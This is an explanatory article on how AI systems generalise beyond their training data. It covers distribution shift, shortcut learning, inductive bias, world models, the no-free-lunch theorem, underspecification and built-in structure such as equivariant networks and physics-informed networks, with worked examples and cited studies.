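# How inductive biases and world models let AI systems generalise beyond their training data

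## What does it mean to generalise beyond the training distribution?

In machine learning, generalisation is a system's ability to give correct outputs for inputs that were not in its training data. Engineers collect examples, such as X-ray images labelled with diagnoses, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs match the examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. The system is useful only if it also handles new cases, which may differ from the old ones, as when a hospital buys a different scanner or a summer is hotter than any on record. What the system does then depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it extend the examples in one way rather than another. It may also depend on whether the system has acquired a world model, a working account of how its surroundings change.

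### Training data, test data and the source they share

Engineers usually check a system by splitting their data at random into a training set, used to fit the system, and a test set, used only to score it. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same process. Statisticians treat that process as a probability distribution, the *training distribution*, and describe the examples as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from that distribution.

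A little notation makes it easier to see how far such a test reaches. Call the training distribution P. The *loss* is a number for how far an output lies from the correct answer, and the *risk* under P is the average loss over everything that P can produce. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, since nobody holds all the data. Ordinary training therefore minimises the average loss on the training examples, a method with the name empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Now suppose the system goes to work on data from another distribution, Q. Its risk there splits into three parts:

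risk under Q = average training loss + (risk under P − average training loss) + (risk under Q − risk under P)

Classical learning theory deals with the gap between the training loss and the risk under P, which a held-out test set measures. The change of distribution adds a further gap, between the risk under P and the risk under Q, and a sample from P alone carries no information about it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, generalisation to a new environment is possible only if that environment is related in some way to those already observed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a passed test as a kind of contract that covers only average performance on future data from P.

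A held-out test catches one common failure, overfitting to the training sample. A system with enough adjustable parameters can memorise its training examples, including their accidental patterns, and then score badly on new examples from the same distribution. The test exposes this because the accidental patterns in one sample do not recur in another.

A model can also overfit to the source of its data, or *training universe*, which is the simulator, hospital, benchmark or record that produced all the training data and usually the test data too. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that needed a roadside detector for self-driving cars. Real annotated images are expensive, so the company added synthetic ones from a game-rendering engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly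 in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned that texture. This is a teaching anecdote, without a name or a date, but the logic holds. Even a million more test images from that engine would not have revealed the problem, because they would all have had the same roadside texture.

The texture was a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the answer within the training distribution but not outside it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these images correctly: use the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller),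 or use the position. An i.i.d. test set has the same regularities, so all three rules work there too. The network had learned position. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its performance fell to random guessing.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Data are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when they come from a different distribution than the training data. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this label does not identify what changed. Researchers therefore classify shifts by the part of the distribution that changes. We write x for the input and y for the answer.

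In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

In *label shift*, the frequency of each answer, p(y), changes, but the cases with a given answer look the same as before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a medical study that recruits equal numbers of healthy and infected people. A model trained on this data is then used on the general population, where the disease has the same symptoms but is much rarer.

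In *concept shift*, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the relation between inputs and labels, p(y | x), changes. For example, an article about a city council is local news to a paper in that city and world news to a paper abroad. This shift is hard to notice because it can't be seen in the inputs alone. If everyone swapped the words "cat" and "dog", unlabelled pet photographs would look the same as before.

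Shift can also come from how people gather data. Dive into Deep Learning gives a first-hand account of a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the startup took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could then separate sick from healthy almost perfectly by age, hormones or alcohol consumption, but it would have been of little use for telling sick older men from healthy ones.

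The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight the training examples and retrain the model. Each example's weight is the probability of its input in the new setting divided by its probability in training. This requires a sample of inputs from the new setting but no new labels. The method fails when the new setting produces inputs that had zero probability in training, because calculating their weights would mean dividing by zero.

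### Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation

A distribution's *support* is the set of inputs it can produce. More data eventually helps inside the support but may not help outside it, because sampling never yields a label there. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that this can make every learner fail, because even a training distribution with infinitely many possible inputs may miss the part of the input space where two candidate answers differ.

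An invented example shows what can be new about an input. A system uses temperature and humidity to predict how many hours a coat of paint takes to dry. Its records come from a workshop where temperatures ranged from 10 to 30 °C and humidity from 30 to 90 per cent. The workshop had cool, dry days, cool, damp days and hot, dry days, but no hot, damp days.

- *Interpolation* is a prediction for 17 °C and 62 per cent, when the records hold days a little cooler, warmer, drier and damper. The exact pair is new, but it lies within the support.
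- *Recombination* is a prediction for 28 °C and 85 per cent. The records hold many days at 28 °C and many at 85 per cent, and none with both.
- *Extrapolation* is a prediction for 40 °C, a temperature that never occurred.

*Compositional generalisation* is correct behaviour on recombinations. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for world models, defines the *combinatorial gap* as every combination of factor values that is missing from training, even though each value appears there individually. The omissions are usually systematic. In recordings of an expert pushing a block to a target, for instance, positions far from the block appear almost entirely with movements towards it. More data will not easily close the gap, because ten factors with ten values each already allow ten billion combinations.

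Recombination is not necessarily easier than extrapolation. Suppose paint in the workshop takes 4 hours to dry on a cool dry day, 2 hours on a hot dry day and 10 hours on a cool damp day. If heat halves the drying time whatever the humidity, paint will take 5 hours on a hot damp day. If heat takes 2 hours off whatever the humidity, it will take 8. Both rules fit all three records. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) call this task "out-of-combination" in *Learning to Extrapolate*, and note that without further assumptions it may be just as hard as predicting for values never seen. With the right assumption, such as that drying time is a function of temperature multiplied by a function of humidity, the three known times determine the fourth.

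Older experiments suggest a rough order of difficulty. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018) tested one network on puzzles of all three kinds. Its performance fell least on interpolation, more on new combinations of familiar elements, and most on extrapolation. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained over 2,000 image models to estimate properties such as an object's size. When a property went beyond its training range, the models tended to output a value from inside that range. Both studies used older networks, so their results may not hold for current ones.

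Researchers define "interpolation" in different ways. Schott and colleagues use it for values that they removed from the training data altogether. In the workshop this would mean having no records between 18 and 20 °C, so a test at 19 °C would fall inside the range of temperatures but outside the support. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a geometric definition, in which a new point counts as interpolation only if it lies within the convex hull of the training points, the smallest shape without dents that encloses them all. They argue that this almost never happens in data with more than 100 dimensions. Each pixel of a photograph is a dimension, so by that definition practically every successful image classifier extrapolates all the time. The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation becomes useful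 once someone has named the factors that matter, such as temperature and humidity for paint.

### Inductive bias

The workshop records leave the choice between 5 and 8 hours open, so a system that gives an answer must choose on some other basis. That basis is its *inductive bias*. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition in 1980, describing bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote it in their 1995 survey of the subject.

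A basis for generalising beyond the training data can come from several places. Fitting a straight line assumes that the relationship stays linear outside the data, and if it does, the fit will extrapolate. A network's architecture also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have taken the shortcut of telling the stars from the moons by their position. The training procedure and chance matter too. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks that differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes details such as the starting values, could perform equally well on held-out data and still behave differently on shifted data.

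"Bias" is a neutral term here. A learner without any bias would have no basis for choosing an answer on a new input, but by the no-free-lunch theorem, no bias suits every possible problem.

### Two senses of "world model"

The idea of a world model is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out actions on it before taking them. Similarly, an engineer can compare bridge designs without building each one and running a train over it. Craik used "model" to mean something that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects under consideration, whether or not it looks like that process. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, does not resemble the sea, but it closely follows the height of the tide. Craik added that any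 such model is bound to break down somewhere, because it differs from the original.

In AI, the term "world model" has a fairly definite meaning when an agent, a program that chooses actions, uses the model to plan. The model takes the current state of an environment and a possible action, and predicts the next state. Feeding each prediction back into the model produces a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted states, so the agent can compare plans before it acts. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces this use to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls such models explicit because the agent can directly access the learned rule for how one state leads to the next.

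Other researchers use "world model" to mean structure inside a system that nobody built as a simulator. Engineers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text. Suppose one trained on written records of a board game came to track where the pieces stand because this improved its predictions. That internal board would be an *implicit world model*. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) thinks it plausible that prediction alone can produce something like this, since text describes many actions and their consequences.

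Sources disagree about whether today's AI systems have a coherent model of the world. In Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, the computer scientist Angjoo Kanazawa says language models have "a very good world model", though researchers do not understand how it works. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* disagrees, saying that today's systems appear to hold "bags of heuristics", separate rules of thumb that do not add up to one consistent picture.

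Researchers do not agree on what "world model" means. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition and notes that the name is now applied even to video generators that do not represent actions at all. Papers also differ in what they mean by "explicit" and "implicit" world models. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) reserves "explicit" for hand-programmed simulators and calls every learned model implicit, including those that agents use for planning.

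## Why can no system generalise without assumptions?

An object dropped from rest falls 4.9t² metres in t seconds, if air resistance is negligible. Suppose someone who doesn't know this formula measures the fall only between 0.8 and 1.0 seconds, and draws a straight line through the first and last measurements. Inside that interval, the line stays within 5 centimetres of the true distance. At 3 seconds, the line gives 22.5 metres, but the object has fallen 44.1 metres.

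Precise measurements would expose the 5-centimetre gap and rule out the line, but other wrong curves would remain. Adding 100(t − 0.8)(t − 0.9)(t − 1.0) to the true formula gives a curve that matches it exactly at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 seconds and stays within 4 centimetres of it in between, yet gives 968 metres at 3 seconds. However many points someone measures, curves that pass through all of them can give any distance at later times. A physicist chooses the parabola because she assumes that gravity accelerates the body at a constant rate, which she knows from evidence outside those 0.2 seconds. That assumption also has limits, since a skydiver stops accelerating once air resistance balances gravity.

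*Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), a review, traces the problem to the philosopher David Hume, who asked in 1748 what justifies inferring things we have not observed from things we have. We can't justify it by pointing out that patterns have continued before, because that argument relies on the same kind of inference.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a learning system labels objects 0 or 1 based on three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible inputs. The training data give the labels for six of them. The other two can be labelled in four ways. The table shows how many correct labels two different guesses contain in each case.

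| True labels of the two unseen inputs | Guess 0, 0 | Guess 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The other two possible guesses also average one right answer out of two. Analysing the six known labels more cleverly wouldn't help the system, because all four completions match them.

Wolpert (1996) proved the general result, one of the "no-free-lunch" theorems, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms, each does better than the other on unseen inputs for the same number of possible targets. One example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between methods, which holds back part of the data, tests each method on it, and keeps the one with the lowest error. Averaged over all possible targets, it does only as well as "anti-cross-validation", which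 keeps the method with the highest error.

The theorem covers only inputs absent from the training data, since a system can answer the others from memory. It also requires a loss that treats each answer as either right or wrong. With squared error, Wolpert notes, some algorithms beat others on average. For example, if labels are 0 or 1, a guess of ½ always has an error of ¼, while a guess of 0 or 1 has an average error of ½. But this advantage comes from hedging, which a system could do without looking at any data.

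In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert concluded that anyone who fits a function to a training set and then uses it in the real world is making an assumption about the physical universe, whether or not they state it.

### Why learning works anyway

Machine learning works in practice, often with the same few methods on very different problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, explain this by challenging the average in Wolpert's theorem, which gives every possible labelling equal weight. They measure data by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of tosses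 itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more is below one in 500,000.

Nearly all the labellings in Wolpert's average are noise, with no rule to find, but real data are different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real tables and photographs to far smaller sizes than random labels would allow.

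They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas grew longer. Training on human text cannot fully explain this, because untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights also produced simple repeating strings much more often than chance would. In another test, they turned tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and gave them to convolutional networks. The networks generalised well even though they suit photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, which was not true of the tables.

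A preference for simplicity can also determine whether a network generalises at all. In *Complexity Dynamics of Learning Systems*, DeMoss (2025) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. He estimated each network's complexity from how far its weights could be compressed. With regularisation, a penalty that pushes training towards simpler solutions, complexity rose while the network memorised its examples and fell when it began to answer new problems correctly. Without the penalty, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised.

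All of this is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, because it supplies the assumption the theorem requires, that the world tends to produce data with short descriptions. That assumption is a claim about the world, and it can be wrong in a particular case. DeMoss gives the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which has infinitely many continuations, though most people would say 32. But if every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest possible number of regions is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, and 31 for six.

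### Strict and soft assumptions

An engineer can build in an assumption by forbidding everything that breaks it, for instance by allowing only straight lines. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for a *soft* inductive bias, which permits almost any solution but makes some cheaper than others. His running example is a polynomial with many powers of x, trained to minimise

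loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is a number greater than 1. Each higher power costs more, so it comes in only where it improves the fit enough to pay for itself. Wilson compared a 2nd-order polynomial, an ordinary 15th-order one and a 15th-order one with a penalty of this kind, on three problems with varying amounts of data. The last was as good as or better than the others throughout.

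For the falling body, whether the data override the soft assumption depends on how many measurements there are and how accurate they are. Suppose the penalty on t² is heavy. With only a few measurements that scatter by 10 centimetres, the learner will stay close to the line and be badly wrong at 3 seconds. With enough measurements accurate to a millimetre, the misfit of the line will outweigh the penalty, and the learner will move towards the parabola.

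There is a guarantee behind this approach. Before seeing any data, give every rule a weight p, with all the weights adding up to 1 at most. If errors count as 0 or 1 and there are n independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule satisfies

risk under P ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Suppose n is 50,000 and δ is 1 per cent. A rule with a 1,000-bit description might get the weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and its true error is at most 8.4 percentage points above its training error. With a 10,000-bit description, the margin grows to 26 points. The formula does not include the number of adjustable parameters, so a huge network can still have a useful guarantee if training finds a solution that compresses well. Wilson notes that researchers have obtained meaningful bounds of this type for models with billions of parameters.

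The guarantee covers only new data from the training distribution P. In the falling-body example, it would apply to further measurements between 0.8 and 1.0 seconds, but not to one at 3 seconds.

### A bound for changed data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound that does reach a new distribution Q. It concerns systems that answer yes or no, chosen from some fixed class of classifiers. For every classifier in the class,

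error under Q ≤ error under P + distance between P and Q + λ

The error under P is the familiar one, which a held-out test set estimates.

The distance depends on the class of classifiers. For each pair of classifiers in the class, the rate at which they disagree on inputs from P may differ from the rate on inputs from Q. The distance is the largest such difference. Estimating it takes inputs from both distributions but no labels. In practice, engineers approximate such distances by training a classifier to tell P's inputs from Q's. The better it does, the further apart the distributions are. With finite samples, the bound also needs a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

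The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the smallest sum of errors under P and Q that any classifier in the class achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well under both, so we can't expect training on P alone to produce one that does well under Q.

The proof compares any classifier h with the best joint classifier, h\*. The error of h under Q is at most the error of h\* under Q plus the rate at which the two disagree under Q. That rate is at most their disagreement rate under P plus the distance, by the definition of the distance. Their disagreement rate under P is at most the sum of their errors under P. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

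The stars and moons from the previous section show how weak this bound can be. Both the shape rule and the position rule classified every training image correctly, so the error under P is zero. The shape rule also works on the rearranged images, so λ is zero if the network can represent that rule. But the two rules always agree on the training images and disagree on about half of the rearranged ones, so the distance is at least 0.5. The bound therefore allows the random guessing that Geirhos and colleagues observed. The bound is the same for a network that learned shape and makes no mistakes, because the distance depends on the worst pair of rules in the class, not on the classifier that training found.

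λ is the harder problem in practice, because nobody can compute it without labels from Q. In the earlier example of swapping "cat" and "dog", a perfect pet classifier has no error under P and the distance is zero, yet after the swap it is wrong every time. The whole failure sits in λ, which equals 1, since any classifier's error rates before and after the swap add up to 1.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to this best joint classifier, and that an absolute guarantee would need stronger assumptions about how P and Q are related. A more flexible class of models may contain a better joint classifier, which lowers λ, but it also contains more pairs of classifiers that agree on P and disagree on Q, which can increase the distance. For a large neural network, the distance can come close to its maximum of 1, which makes the bound useless because it then allows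 error rates of up to about 100 per cent.

### Where simplicity misleads

If several rules fit the training data, a preference for simplicity favours the simplest, which may be the wrong one for a new setting. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling swans from bears. Colour usually works but fails on polar bears, so shape is a better rule, though it is harder to learn.

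To test how far networks go in this direction, the researchers built data that separated the simple clue from the complicated one. Each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph at the bottom. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half gave the answer. The researchers trained four standard image networks, then shuffled each half separately. Shuffling the photographs hardly changed the outputs, but shuffling the digits made them unrelated to the right answer. The networks had the capacity to use the photographs, since one of the same designs reached 95.4 per cent accuracy on the cars and trucks alone.

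The preference for simplicity can reduce accuracy even without a change of distribution. The digit was an easier clue and a perfect one on the training data, but in another experiment Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less reliable than the complicated ones. In this artificial data, a simple feature predicted the label 95 per cent of the time and several complicated features predicted it 100 per cent of the time. The networks still used only the simple feature and stopped at about 95 per cent on test data, even after a search over training settings. With that feature removed, they learned the complicated ones and reached 100 per cent.

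The researchers tried averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks. They also tried adversarial training, which adds inputs altered to fool the network. Neither of these common remedies helped much, and the outputs still did not depend on the complicated features.

These data sets were built to separate the two kinds of clue, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations had relied on partly artificial data because there was no general and rigorous definition of a "feature". They supply one and establish the bias under it, though only for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can cause harm even without an obvious shortcut. When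 the training data were balanced between groups, the bias could still make a model perform worse on one group because that group's examples were more complex for the model.

### Underspecification

Shah's networks all relied on the same clue, whatever their design. In other cases an engineer's assumptions are too weak to determine what a system learns, so chance determines it instead. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many different systems that do equally well on held-out data. To look for this, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and gave the resulting systems *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to probe behaviour that an ordinary test set misses.

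Their largest image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a bigger model first trained on a much larger collection of images. The BiT copies differed in the random details of their final training. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
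|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On the ordinary test set, the copies had almost the same scores. On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much, and a copy's ordinary score poorly predicted its score on the corrupted images. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16 per cent of ordinary images and on 51 per cent of the images with unusual settings.

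The average drop matters more than the spread between copies, though. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points, and accuracy fell by most of that amount in every copy. Choosing a better random seed would recover a few points, so underspecification explains the differences between copies much better than it explains why they all do badly.

Even a small difference between copies would be serious in some uses. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera not used in training. The copies' results varied more on that camera than on the standard test set. Two copies had stated their confidence about equally reliably on the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one. A hospital that bought one of them could not tell from the standard test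 results whether it had the more or the less reliable copy.

The seed can also affect which shortcut a system learns. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how closely each version's association of professions with men or women followed the actual share of women in those jobs. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. These are old models, and the figures should not be carried over to current ones, but it is still true that if two systems score the same on an ordinary test, the test cannot be used to choose the better one.

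Underspecification can occur without a neural network, and even when the model is correct. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a textbook model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from the early data. A β of 1.3 with a D of 1 day gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, as does a β of 0.35 with a D of 20 days. The two early curves are practically identical, but about 3 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 58 per cent at the peak of the second. In the simulation, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of D from which the fitting procedure started. Epidemiologists who advise governments get around this by using studies of the virus in patients to help estimate D, and surveys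 of how often people meet to help estimate β.

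## How does built-in structure help when data are scarce or noisy?

Engineers can supply knowledge that the training data lack by building it into a neural network or its training. Each added fact rules out some of the functions that fit the data, so the network needs fewer measurements to choose among the rest. The knowledge usually concerns symmetries, how objects affect each other, or the equations that a process obeys.

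### Symmetry

If someone shifts a photograph of a cat to the right, the outline of the cat shifts by the same amount. A function that traces outlines should therefore be *equivariant* to shifts. For a function f and a transformation g, such as a shift or a rotation, this means

f(gx) = g f(x)

Transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming its output. If the output should not change, as with the label "cat", then f(gx) = f(x) and f is *invariant*.

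Convolutional networks show how much built-in structure can reduce what a network has to learn from data. A layer that marks edges, for example, might turn a 32×32 greyscale image into another of the same size, each with 1,024 pixels. If the layer is fully connected, every output pixel has its own weight for every input pixel, which makes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. The layer then has to learn what an edge looks like separately at each position.

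Now suppose the layer must be equivariant to shifts, with pixels that leave one side of the image re-entering on the other. The weight between two pixels can then depend only on the displacement from one to the other, which leaves 1,024 weights, one for each possible displacement. A 3×3 convolution also assumes that an output pixel depends only on the input pixel at the same position and its eight neighbours, so only 9 weights remain. The layer uses the same weights at every position, so learning to detect an edge in one corner of a training image lets it detect such edges everywhere.

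Equivariance also guarantees some generalisation beyond the training distribution. If the true relation F has the same symmetry as the model f, the model's error on an input x rotated by g is g f(x) − g F(x). This is the original error rotated, so its size is unchanged. A model that accurately predicts the forces on a molecule in one orientation will therefore do so in every orientation, even if the training data contained only one. This does not guarantee accuracy on a different molecule.

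If a model has the wrong symmetry built in, more training data cannot correct the resulting errors. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a digit classifier that is invariant to half-turns must give both the same label.

### Objects and relations

Chemists who simulate a material need the force on every atom at every moment. Quantum-mechanical calculations supply these forces accurately but slowly, so researchers train a network, called a *machine-learned interatomic potential*, on a limited number of them to predict the rest. Every training example requires a slow calculation, so this is a good field for testing how much built-in structure helps.

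Many of these models are *graph networks*, which represent a system as objects connected by relations. The objects here are atoms, and a link joins any two atoms closer than a cutoff distance. Each atom carries a list of numbers. In every layer, it receives a message from each neighbour, adds the messages up and updates its own numbers. The same rule produces all the messages, so what the network learns about one pair of atoms applies to every similar pair. Renumbering the atoms does not change the result, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, and the same network can handle ten atoms or ten thousand.

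*E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2021) introduced NequIP, a graph network with rotational equivariance. Common earlier designs used only numbers that stay the same when a molecule turns, such as the distances between atoms. In NequIP, atoms also carry vectors and more complex geometric quantities that turn with the molecule, so the messages passed between atoms can include directions. The network predicts an energy and derives the forces from the slope of that energy, which guarantees that the forces conserve energy.

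The researchers could switch off the directional part without changing the rest of the network. The table gives the average force error for aspirin, in meV/Å, with 1,000 configurations for training and validation.

| Geometric quantities in the network | Force error |
|---|---|
| Plain numbers only | 41.9 |
| With vectors | 12.9 |
| With second-order quantities as well | 8.7 |
| With third-order quantities as well | 8.5 |

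The version with plain numbers also has rotational symmetry built in, since distances do not change when a molecule turns. The gain therefore comes from a way of building in the symmetry that keeps information about direction.

Batzner and colleagues trained the plain and directional versions on between 10 and 1,000 structures of liquid water. The directional versions had lower force errors at every size, and their lead grew with more data. The error of such models usually follows a power law, aNᵇ, where N is the number of training examples and b is negative. Different methods tend to share the same b on a given data set and differ only in a, but here b was more negative for the directional versions. This remained true when the plain version had as many weights as a directional one. On a lithium conductor, NequIP's average force error fell from 109.9 meV/Å with 10 structures to 28.4 with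 100 and 8.3 with 1,000.

The claim that NequIP can learn from a thousandth of the usual data needs some qualification. Batzner and colleagues trained it on 133 structures of water and ice and compared it with DeepMD, an earlier model trained on 133,500. With one setting of the loss, NequIP's force errors were between 10 and 12 meV/Å, while DeepMD's were between 25 and 43. But NequIP's energy errors were larger on all four kinds of water and ice. Another setting reduced most of the energy errors but raised the force errors above DeepMD's on three of the four. The 133 structures also contain more data than their number suggests. A structure of N atoms supplies 3N + 1 numbers to learn from, or 577 for 192 atoms of water, so the whole training set contained more than 76,000 numbers.

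One experiment tested NequIP outside its training distribution. Researchers trained the model on 1,000 structures of molten lithium phosphate at 3,000 K and used it to simulate the glass that forms when the melt cools to 600 K. The simulation reproduced the distances and angles between atoms in the glass almost perfectly. The average force error was 24.8 meV/Å on the glass and 38.6 meV/Å on the melt, but these figures are not directly comparable because forces are probably weaker in the cooler material.

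### Known equations

Sometimes the process obeys an equation that scientists already know. A *physics-informed neural network* (PINN) takes a place and a time and outputs a quantity such as temperature. Engineers train it to minimise

loss = misfit to the measurements + λ × misfit to the equation

where λ sets how much the equation counts. The network is a smooth formula, so software can calculate its rates of change at any point and check them against the equation. This requires no measurement at that point. Engineers can therefore scatter thousands of such checks across the gaps between their sensors.

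The falling body from the previous section shows how much built-in structure can help. Suppose someone takes five evenly spaced readings between 0.8 and 1.0 seconds, each with a typical error of 1 centimetre. If she fits a parabola with all three coefficients free, her prediction for 3 seconds will typically be wrong by 4.7 metres. If she also uses the equation, which fixes the acceleration at 9.8 m/s², she only has to estimate the starting position and speed, and her typical error drops to 13 centimetres. The equation also reduces the effect of noise, because a curve with a fixed acceleration cannot bend to follow each inaccurate reading as a more flexible curve can, so the errors partly cancel out.

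The gain from building in an equation depends on having the right one. A skydiver whose speed levels off at 50 m/s falls about 820 metres in 20 seconds, but an equation that ignores air resistance and assumes constant acceleration gives 1,960 metres. Penalising a network for departing from constant acceleration would pull it towards the wrong answer wherever it has no measurements.

*Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) cites successes for physics-informed neural networks, including work that recovered the velocity and pressure of a fluid from images of its flow. The paper's own experiments show that training can fail even if the physical equation is exactly right.

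They took one of the simplest equations in physics, in which a wave travels at a constant speed β without changing shape:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

The wave starts as sin(x) on a ring, so the solution is sin(x − βt), where β is the wave's speed. The researchers gave the network the starting shape and the equation, tried many training settings and averaged at least ten runs. The network found the solution for slow waves. The table gives its relative error for faster waves and the result of a different training schedule.

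| Wave speed β | Ordinary training | Staged training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |

Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100 per cent, so at the highest speed the network had learned almost nothing. Staged training used the same network but began with a slow wave and raised the speed in stages, starting each stage from the weights of the last. This worked, so the network must have been able to represent the solution all along.

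Krishnapriyan and colleagues conclude that the equation term makes the loss hard to minimise. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, and for fast waves it got stuck at poor solutions. The problem is harder because a constant value satisfies this equation perfectly, and only the starting shape rules it out. Lowering λ made the loss easier to minimise but produced solutions that broke the equation. In a second problem, where a substance reacts and spreads, the error was 93 per cent when the network had to learn the whole time span at once and 2.4 per cent when it advanced in short steps. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) attributes the failures to overfitting.

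### The case against building structure in

Sutton (2019) took the opposite view in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computing power had proved the most effective by a large margin. If computing power were constant, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and more of it usually becomes available in little more time than a research project takes. Sutton concluded that engineers should build in only methods that can discover structure such as space, objects and symmetries, not the structure itself.

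Evidence from image recognition seems to support his view. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, so they assume less than convolutional networks do. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) introduced a measure of equivariance, which is how closely a network's output follows a transformation of its input. The paper found that model size, the amount of data or the training recipe could affect equivariance more than the architecture did. Even networks designed to be equivariant partly lost this property in their internal steps.

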